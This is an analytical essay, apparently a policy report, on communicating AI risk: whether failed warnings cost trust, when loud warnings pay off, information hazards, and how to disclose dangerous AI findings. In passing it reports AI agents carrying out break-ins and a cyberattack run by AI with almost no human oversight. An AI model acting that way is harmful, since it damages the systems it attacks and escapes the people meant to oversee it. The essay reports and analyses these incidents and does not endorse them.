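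They reasoned that the public was hearing urgent warnings, although AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. In the meantime people would enjoy the benefits of AI and suffer the more ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers had emphasised, but nothing close to a catastrophe. By 2028 the warnings of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and resources, came to look to its critics. But the danger might then be about to begin, and politicians who had already staked their reputations on the issue would be harder to persuade a second time.

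Their remedy was mostly to change the wording. Advocates should admit that they didn't know the date and that it could easily be more than a decade away, and explain that the work had to start now because it would take so long. They should also avoid needless fights with the AI ethics researchers, who were likely to look right in five years.

Other people in the same community disagreed about what a slow decade would look like. Some thought AI would do so many impressive things that nobody would look back on 2023 as a false alarm. Others replied that impressive technology can seem harmless. People would use AI every day, see no disaster, and conclude that the "doomers" had tried to slow down something wonderful.

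In 2025 the pessimists seemed to be right, at least about the White House, where Vance and Sacks dismissed much of the talk about safety. Events in 2026 favour the optimists, because Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents made many politicians interested again. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the break-ins in a letter to Amodei, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*. The public doesn't seem to have lost interest in the meantime. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60% of people were worried about losing control of AI, a figure that had held steady, though other polls found that concern about AI's harms had declined.

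However, dangerous capabilities and real incidents revived the politicians' interest, and impressive products alone might not have. The 2023 argument also hasn't been tested fairly. It was about a world in which AI stays well short of catastrophe for a decade or more, but only three and a half years have passed, and AI has advanced faster than most people expected. If progress stalled in 2027, we would start to find out whether the worry was justified.

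### Did the warnings name a date?

Most of the famous warnings about AI have not failed, because they set no deadline. The 2023 statement on extinction risk gives no date, and neither does the open letter from that spring asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. But the journalist Kevin Roose said at a conference in December 2024 that people were discounting safety advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

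An AI safety writer then looked for the failed predictions and publicly asked critics for examples, but found none that was both specific and clearly wrong. The search was informal, and most people who saw the request probably sympathised with the writer already. Still, critics who accused advocates of crying wolf usually pointed to calls for regulation, which are not predictions. Someone can want strict rules for a type of model while thinking each model of that type has only a small chance of causing a disaster.

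Some of the proposals did look foolish later. One policy group wanted strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, fewer than Meta had already used to train a model that anyone could download. Legislators who remember such a proposal may not care that it was technically not a forecast.

Advocates have since become more willing to name dates, most obviously in *AI 2027*. In mid-2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people worried about AI reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and little seemed to have changed. A commenter replied that most people with fairly short timelines expected the crucial period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. The commenter was right about the forecasts, but outsiders may still judge everyone by the most memorable date, as Ord fears.

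Leaving out the date avoids this problem, but then nobody can tell whether the warning has failed or succeeded, so it does little to earn trust. The post's author complained that the danger always seemed to be getting closer without ever arriving.

Warnings are better when they give a probability, at least if the audience understands it. For example, an official might think a new adviser is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. When a reliable adviser gives a harm a 10% chance, it happens 10% of the time. When an alarmist does, it happens 1% of the time. If the first harm doesn't happen, the official should lower the chance that the adviser is reliable from 50% to 48%. After five such warnings in a row with no harm, it should be 38%. If the adviser had said 90% instead, and such warnings came true 90% of the time from a reliable adviser but still only 1% of the time from an alarmist,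 a single warning with no harm would lower the chance to about 9%.

By the earlier break-even rule, a precaution that costs 1% as much as the disaster it prevents is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Even an adviser who judges the odds perfectly will therefore raise many false alarms. If officials punish each false alarm, they will end up with advisers who warn only when disaster is nearly certain.

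### Failed forecasts of capability and of harm

A forecast of harm from AI can fail because the capability arrives late, in which case the danger may only be further off. It can also fail because the capability arrives and the harm doesn't follow. Listeners should then consider that the danger may be smaller than the advocate thought, perhaps because criminals prefer older methods or an attack needs skills that AI doesn't supply.

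By late 2026, forecasts of AI capability had a much better record than forecasts of harm. Most forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve, so an official would be wrong to ignore the next capability forecast on the grounds that "they always exaggerate." But several of the best-known predicted misuses, such as mass-produced propaganda from GPT-2, had not happened on the scale people feared. Advocates would lose less credibility if they gave the two forecasts separately, with a probability for each. Otherwise, a listener who hears "AI will soon be able to do this, and people will die" may dismiss the whole statement when nobody dies, even though the capability forecast was right.

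People may also prevent the harm by acting on the warning. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, and in the 1990s programmers feared that in 2000 these programs would act as if it were 1900, causing failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. Programmers spent years repairing the code, at a cost of roughly $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that fears about the "Y2K bug" had been unfounded.

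But the fault was real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer with an uncorrected date error miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, since Italy, South Korea and Russia did far less and also had few serious failures. However, those countries may have had fewer old systems and benefited from repairs software companies had already made for other customers. More than 25 years later, it is still hard to say how much damage the work prevented.

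Successful prevention makes the original warning look mistaken, which people often call the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase for something else, a health measure that does a lot for a population but little for each person in it. Poor communication made the problem worse. By late 1999 governments were fairly confident that the repairs would work, but much of the public still expected trouble, so the quiet New Year surprised them. When people act on a warning, the advocate who gave it should therefore say so publicly and lower the stated risk before the deadline passes.

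Advocates can also misuse the paradox by excusing any failed prediction with "our warning worked." *Consider chilling out in 2028* predicted this would happen if *AI 2027* turned out to be wrong, and asked people to agree beforehand on what they would expect to see if the warning had changed events and what they would expect if it had been mistaken. This is easier for some risks than others. When Mythos finds a flaw in software and the developer repairs it, outsiders can check that the flaw existed. If a company's safeguards dissuade someone from trying to make a biological weapon, there may be no record.

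### Do false alarms change what people do?

Researchers have studied this question mainly with tornado warnings. About three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, and this proportion, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the areas. They estimated that when the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), there were 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying result in the literature, but it is indirect. Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether people took shelter, so areas with many false alarms could have had more casualties for some other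 reason.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They telephoned 804 people in counties that had recently had a tornado or a warning, usually within a few weeks of the event, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

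Most of these people hadn't noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65% rated their frequency as one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of the counties had been false. The actual share of false alarms didn't predict the share that people perceived, and the perceived share didn't predict what they did. So false alarms may make people less responsive even if they don't notice or remember them, perhaps because they copy neighbours who ignore warnings. Or the counties might differ in some way that the survey missed. Only 11% of the households that Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part, all by landline, and the researchers urge "significant caution" about the result.

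A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It matched four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States to county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have acted. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. The surveys therefore can't show much about what happens when a reliable source becomes unreliable.

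Extreme cases are easier to interpret. Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam whose evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off for no reason. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would still feel a rush of panic but now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

### What happens when forecasters add a probability?

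Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from that of other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Managers who didn't salt were fined $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

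A computer advised the students when to salt. For some groups it recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of its recommendations that proved unnecessary fell from 68% at the 10% threshold to 53% at the 40% threshold. Average trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer. But the students followed the advice most closely at the 20% and 30% thresholds, and at 40% their decisions got slightly worse, perhaps because the computer was missing too many freezing nights.

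Half of the advised groups also saw the probability of freezing. Among students whose computer used the correct 20% threshold, those who saw the probability made better decisions and followed the advice more. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which reduces the number of warnings, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decisions. So a forecaster who wants people to listen should probably try giving the odds before issuing fewer warnings. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn describe the cry-wolf effect they found as moderate.

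In an earlier experiment with the same game, students who first received several inaccurate forecasts didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved. A new advocate whose first prediction fails could face the same problem, although an official may take longer than one session to form a lasting opinion of a real organisation.

Staying silent can damage trust as well. Ripberger and others, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. After the deadly tornadoes of 2011, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms. In Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false, the local forecaster James Spann was certain that false alarms had killed people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As the headline suggests, reducing false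 alarms led forecasters to miss more tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons and Sutter's estimates imply that the Weather Service couldn't save lives overall by trading more missed tornadoes for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

### How far does this carry over to AI?

Someone in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year and find out within an hour whether each was right. An official hears far fewer warnings about AI, may wait years for the result, and may disagree with others about what the result was. These differences should make it harder for officials to learn from experience, but they also give each warning more influence on the speaker's reputation. Unlike with tornadoes, there are also lobbyists who collect old AI forecasts and quote them at hearings.

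People's opinion of a failed warning depends on why they think it failed. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning that had never been justified, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) therefore recommends openness, which can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source. AI forecasters can do the same by publishing their reasoning in advance and explaining their errors afterwards, as *AI 2027* has in its regular updates.

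Experiments on AI warnings have not tested whether failed warnings make people ignore later ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about existential risks.

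So a dramatic warning needn't displace other worries, at least among ordinary readers in the few minutes after they see it. Officials' time and budgets are more limited, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how warnings affect institutions' agendas and funding. The experiments also don't show what happens when a warning proves wrong, because they ended before anyone could find out.

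To test which messages would move people to act, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time in October 2025, drawn at random from a set of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues think the existential risk message never had much appeal, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low throughout years of warnings. Low interest today is therefore poor evidence that earlier warnings desensitised people.

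People who haven't heard the argument before may still be open to it. Among 89 people who chose to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. The attendees' high starting estimate shows that they weren't a typical audience. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts' concern shifted only slightly after they read material on AI safety, and the result was inconclusive.

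None of these researchers reminded people of a failed AI warning and then gave them a new one, as a test of desensitisation would require.

### When is a loud warning worth the risk?

Even if a failed warning costs trust, the gain may be larger. Suppose that a government heeds an ordinary warning 30% of the time and that a loud one doubles this to 60% in the early world. In the late world the loud warning fails, and the chance that the government heeds a later warning falls from 30% to *d*. Being heeded is worth the same in both worlds, and *p* is the probability of the early world. The numbers are invented. Loudness is then worthwhile when

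0.30*p* > (0.30 − *d*)(1 − *p*).

| Chance of the early world | Loudness loses if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26.7% |
| 20% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 17.1% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% or more | No value of *d* is low enough |

If the early world has a 20% chance, a fairly small loss of trust makes the loud warning a mistake. If the chance is 50% or more, the warning gains at least as much as it loses, even if the government never listens again.

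Trainor and colleagues' estimates can serve as a very rough stand-in for the trust lost after a failed AI warning. Suppose one failed warning had the same effect as a false-alarm ratio ten points higher. If a later warning would otherwise have a 30% chance of being heeded, the 18% fall in the odds of taking any action would reduce that chance to about 26%, and the 39% fall in the odds of sheltering would reduce it to about 21%. With a 20% chance of early arrival, a loud warning would be worthwhile on the first figure but not on the second. With a 30% chance, it would be worthwhile on both. There is no particular reason to think the effects are the same size, but a moderate effect like these would rule out loud warnings only for people who think early arrival is fairly unlikely.

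The example favors loud warnings in three ways, though. First, it assumes that the loud warning comes true whenever powerful AI arrives early. A warning about one specific misuse may fail even then. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving early, and the misuse has a 40% chance of happening in that case and no chance otherwise, the warning has a 20% chance of coming true. The table's 20% row then applies, not its 50% row. So even an advocate who is confident about timelines can be wrong to stake much on a particular attack.

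It also assumes that being loud doubles the chance of being heeded. If being loud raised that chance only from 30% to 40%, and the early world had a 50% chance, a loud warning would be a mistake whenever *d* was below 20%. Dramatic warnings have tended to lead to meetings and voluntary programmes more often than to laws, so the smaller increase may be more realistic for an advocate who wants a binding law.

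One failure may damage more than one later warning, and is likely to when officials see separate groups as a single movement. If it damages two, each as valuable as the first, and the early world has a 50% chance, being loud is the worse choice whenever *d* is below 15%.

A failed warning can still lead to something useful. If a government sets up a testing office because of a false alarm about biological weapons, it still has the office when a real danger appears. Advocates who decide to warn loudly should therefore ask for no-regret measures.

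### Do people doubt the warning or the speaker?

People may also dismiss a warning because they think the speaker profits from it, even if no earlier prediction has failed. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that complained about "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" when the warnings were still new.

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulations that hurt its smaller competitors, and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. (Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to write rules for the industry's own benefit.) He didn't cite a predicted disaster that had failed to happen. Anthropic had supported SB 53 in California. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and replied that simple rules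 with exemptions for start-ups would benefit the whole industry.

The next month Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and modify. By Anthropic's account the harm had already happened, so LeCun can't have been reacting to a false alarm.

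When Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, accusations of self-interest were already routine. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported his call and predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Anthropic's stock market listing made the suspicion worse. In her October letter, Warren pointed out that the company was telling regulators its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while planning the largest share listing in history. The November listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, describes the listing as the culmination of a long campaign to spread fear and rig the rules in Anthropic's favour.

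Some of Anthropic's critics fully believe its warnings. Just before the company's stock market listing, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling it reckless, according to UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, objected that Anthropic's executives talk about possible extinction within a decade while presenting faster development to investors as a competitive advantage. Tegmark thinks the company is making the danger worse, so his criticism doesn't give readers a reason to ignore the next warning, as Wilcox's claim that Anthropic exaggerates the danger does.

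The public accusations fit suspicion of motives much better than desensitisation. Disbelief caused mainly by failed predictions should grow after a deadline passes and affect academics with nothing to sell about as much as companies. Disbelief caused mainly by suspected self-interest should be there from the start, fall mostly on the companies, and continue even when they are right.

But public accusations are a biased sample. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun's employer published open models, so both had interests of their own. An official who has grown tired of AI warnings will probably stop returning calls without explaining why. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because someone who already suspects a company's motives will take a failed forecast as proof.

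Suspicion of AI developers is fairly widespread among the public too. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries, 42% of people thought developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Giving a probability or a range of dates protects an advocate whose forecast fails, but does little for one whom people suspect of selling something. That advocate needs evidence that outsiders can check, or a warning that goes against the advocate's own interests. Anthropic had both with Mythos. A warning in a share prospectus is harder to interpret. It might put off investors, which suggests sincerity, but companies also list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

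Academics and campaigners who own no shares in AI companies can avoid much of this suspicion. But they usually can't see the most capable models before release, so they often have to rely on the companies for evidence. Outside evaluators such as METR are better placed to give warnings people will believe.

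## Can a public warning help someone carry out the misuse?

A public warning can help someone carry out a misuse, mostly by giving them the idea or making them take it seriously. Clark called this a "short- and long-timeline risk". Desensitisation happens only if the predicted harm fails to come, but a would-be attacker can learn from a warning the day it appears, whether powerful AI is two years away or twenty. A mistaken warning may waste the attacker's time, so the danger is greatest when the advocate is right and the warning points to an attack that works.

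This makes loud warnings harder to justify. In the earlier example, being loud raised the chance of being heeded by 0.30 in the early world. If a failed warning lowers that chance by 0.10 in the late world, loudness is worthwhile when *p*, the probability of the early world, is above 25%. Now suppose the warning may also inspire someone, and that the expected harm is worth 0.05 of a heeded warning in both worlds. The condition becomes

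0.30*p* > 0.10(1 − *p*) + 0.05,

so *p* must be above 37.5%. If the expected harm from inspiring someone is 0.30 or more, the loud warning is a mistake even for an advocate who is certain that powerful AI is about to arrive.

### Ideas, attention and means

This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He didn't try to estimate how common or serious such harms are. His definition excludes false information, so it doesn't cover a mistaken warning that inspires an attack, though an advocate should still worry about that.

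Bostrom distinguishes between the idea of an attack, attention to it, and the specific data needed to carry it out, such as a weapon's blueprint. A general idea can be dangerous without any details if the person who hears it has the training to work them out. Just showing that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. Drawing attention to an attack is dangerous because attackers must work out which of countless ways to do harm are worth pursuing, and a warning that singles one out helps them choose.

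Advocates sometimes defend a warning by saying that the information is already public. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that they are supplying the means, but Bostrom thinks further discussion of a public idea can still do harm by making it more prominent. He adds that a vivid description can affect people in ways that dry prose doesn't. Advocates dramatise a misuse to have that effect on policymakers, but they can't stop other people from seeing the dramatisation.

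AI could also make vague warnings more dangerous than they used to be. If a model can supply the missing expertise, someone who has only the idea is closer to being able to act on it. The trial with novices suggests that models from mid-2025 didn't help them much, at least in biology, but an advocate who warns that later models will help also implies that the idea alone has become more dangerous.

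### Al-Qaeda's message about biological weapons

The best-documented case is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it at length. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies had kept saying how worried they were that such weapons were easy to make.

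The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul. The seller said the computers came from Atef's office, so the evidence for the message's origin depends partly on the seller's word. But the programme itself certainly existed, because documents from a laboratory under construction near Kandahar included letters to al-Zawahiri from a microbiologist he had recruited.

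Al-Zawahiri doesn't say in the quoted passages whose warnings he meant. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests they may have included those of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. A photograph of this was allegedly also found in Afghanistan. If Cohen influenced al-Qaeda, the case closely resembles the one Clark had in mind, since a senior official used a prop to make one specific misuse memorable.

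The message is good evidence that Western warnings drew al-Zawahiri's attention to these weapons, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would not have pursued them otherwise. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. In 1998, Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. According to the Long War Journal (2005), one operative was working independently on chemical and biological weapons before April 1999.

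Other evidence is weaker. Almost six weeks before the message, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999) described confessions in an Egyptian military trial that bin Laden's men already had such weapons. Nobody seems to have verified this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* relies on a manuscript by a supposed member of al-Qaeda's ruling council. By that account, the group wanted weapons of mass destruction to deter the United States. That motive doesn't require a Western warning.

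These accounts are compatible with al-Zawahiri's. Al-Qaeda probably wanted some weapon of this kind anyway, and the warnings moved biological ones up its list.

Public warnings that biological weapons were simple to make didn't give al-Qaeda the means to make one. Its programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its microbiologist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and his replacement had to abandon the work when the United States invaded Afghanistan. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, had also failed to make an effective biological weapon. The warnings had therefore exaggerated how easy these weapons were to make, which is the exaggeration most likely to attract an attacker. Saying truthfully that an attack is difficult makes a warning less exciting, but also less likely to encourage someone to try.

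We can't tell from one case how often this happens. The message survived by luck, and groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them left no record of doing so. The message also doesn't show that Cohen was wrong to speak, since his warning may also have led Americans to improve their defences.

### When the most optimistic judge decides

Even if most advocates correctly decide that a misuse is too dangerous to publicise, one who disagrees can publicise it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this is a problem even when everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose several groups know about the same misuse, and each will publicise it if it thinks the benefits exceed the harm. Each group's estimate will be somewhat wrong, and the group with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them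 whether the misuse becomes public, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

In their model, publishing is in fact a mistake, with a value of −1. Each group's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One group then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that it should publish. If *N* groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

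1 − 0.84^*N*,

which is about 50% for four groups and 82% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, wait until the benefits seem to far exceed the harm, or agree to accept a group decision. In the same model, a majority vote among five groups lowers the chance of a mistaken publication from 58% to 3%. Voting would help much less if all five had relied on the same misleading study, because their errors would no longer be independent.

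An advocate who wants to keep a dangerous idea from spreading may have to reveal it when consulting other groups about it. The advocate can sometimes get useful advice by describing only the general type of misuse.

Deferring to the group can also suppress warnings that people need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it throughout history. *Greater Wrong*'s reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a fairer vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included outsiders.

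The objection is persuasive about revealing that a danger exists, especially when the people who know about it work for a company or government that would prefer to keep it secret. It is much less persuasive about publishing the method of an attack. Ellsberg's readers needed to know what their government was doing, but voters can demand protection from an attack without knowing how it works, and nobody can take the method back once it is public. A single group should therefore be much slower to publish a method than to say that there is a problem.

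### Warning without teaching

How widely to spread a warning depends mostly on who has to act on it. If a few companies can fix the problem, an advocate can brief them privately and publish later. Private briefings reach fewer potential attackers, but they can leak. Casagrande's demonstration for White House officials, for example, ended up in the press.

A private warning of this kind can reach the people able to fix a problem without ensuring that they fix it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's creators sent the results to the major AI companies months before publishing them, according to Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI published a plan with possible safeguards for virology, and OpenAI told TIME that it had added protections to its newest models. Anthropic reported its models' scores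 but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought this uneven response showed why voluntary action wasn't enough, and he called for mandatory evaluation.

When the researchers went public, they gave the story exclusively to TIME, which ran it under an alarming headline. Readers learned which chatbots did best at practical virology, which created some attention hazard. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and nobody could learn to make a weapon from the scores.

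Other researchers publish their results but withhold most of the test. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biology tasks with security risks, released two example evaluations and restricted access to the full set of 107. Restricting access also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, sets out a more general system in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Companies would publish their main findings, their general methods and a harmless sample question. They would share detailed accounts of how an attack might happen only with trusted experts and officials. The developer, and sometimes the government, would keep a model's specific weaknesses private until they were fixed or a set time, such as 12 months, had passed.

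Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want companies to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and perhaps less when they find that it has one. Each practice is sensible on its own, but together they let attackers learn where to look from a sudden silence. Bostrom likewise warns that clumsy secrecy makes an idea seem valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Companies could reduce this problem by withholding the same kinds of detail whatever the result.

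Private briefings aren't enough when thousands of organisations have to act. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In their joint statement, they told organisations to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards that don't have these weaknesses, but didn't name the affected algorithms or explain the methods.

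This seems a good balance, because someone who runs a bank's computers can act on the advice without knowing how the attack works. But skilled attackers now know there is something to find, and that two companies found it with AI.

The methods may not stay secret for long. If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could too. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) also relays a Financial Times report that neither company's security would keep out a foreign state's spies. Withholding the methods therefore protects people better from ordinary criminals than from governments, and mainly gives people time to replace the old cryptography.

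The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted the companies to go further and suspend their cryptography research. The companies seem to be continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), and argue that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### Can people trust evidence they can't see?

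Sceptics can't check the details that an advocate withholds. This is a serious problem for AI companies, because many people already suspect them of exaggerating danger for profit. It is especially bad in biology, where much of the key evidence is classified or confidential, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Secrecy can also hide a danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and point out that AI companies often omit basic details of how they ran these tests. They compare this with cases such as Merck obscuring worrying data about its drug Vioxx for years. They recommend that companies give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in their public reports.

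The value of such a statement depends on whether the body checked the finding itself. Suppose an official initially gives a company's secret finding a 50% chance of being sound. If the company would announce 90% of sound findings and 40% of unsound ones, its announcement raises the official's estimate to 69%. If an agency then checks the finding, and its checks confirm 90% of sound findings and 10% of unsound ones, a confirmation raises the estimate to 95%. If the agency merely repeats what companies tell it, it confirms sound and unsound findings equally often, so the estimate stays at 69%.

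The cryptography warning has support of this kind. A few days before the joint statement, the NSA said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The NSA employs expert cryptographers and isn't selling an AI model, so its view should count for a lot. However, the public can't see how it tested the findings. CAISI would be the obvious American body to confirm warnings about other AI risks, but it can't, because the administration bans publication of its assessments.

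Readers can check some evidence themselves, so they need to trust its publisher less. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that didn't affect any system in use. One broke a weakened version of a signature scheme called HAWK within hours. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like this by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The other attack only made it faster to break a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Checking a claim like that may require a formal proof, and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing.

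A company with an attack like the one on HAWK could even prove that it works without revealing the method, by breaking test keys that outsiders had chosen and keeping its code secret. This is possible only if the attack is fast enough to run. Attacks using the December weaknesses may be too slow, since the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat.

How the companies treat their own systems is also evidence. Both are bringing forward their switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, and they would be unlikely to take on that expense for a warning they didn't believe. They could also publish digital fingerprints of their methods now, as Anthropic did with the software flaws Mythos found, and commit to releasing the methods once most organisations have switched. Cryptographers could check the whole claim after that release, but the joint statement gives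 no date for it.

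## Can a policy be written to take effect only if AI advances quickly?

A government can pass a rule now whose main burdens begin only if AI meets a stated condition. If AI advances quickly, the condition is met and the rule takes effect; otherwise the rule stays mostly dormant. This would remove much of the conflict between no-regret and regret-accepting policies, as long as someone can recognize, in time to act, that the condition has been met.

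The best-known policy of this kind is the if-then commitment, a rule agreed in advance that applies only if AI reaches a stated level of capability or risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People could support such a rule without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them soon would expect the rule to require strict safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never would expect it to require little more than testing.

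### The parts of a conditional rule

Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The indicator is how much a model helps a person trying to make one. The threshold is reached when someone with a college education but no deep expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance over 10%. Developers would measure the indicator at first, and Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors and regulators would eventually check their work.

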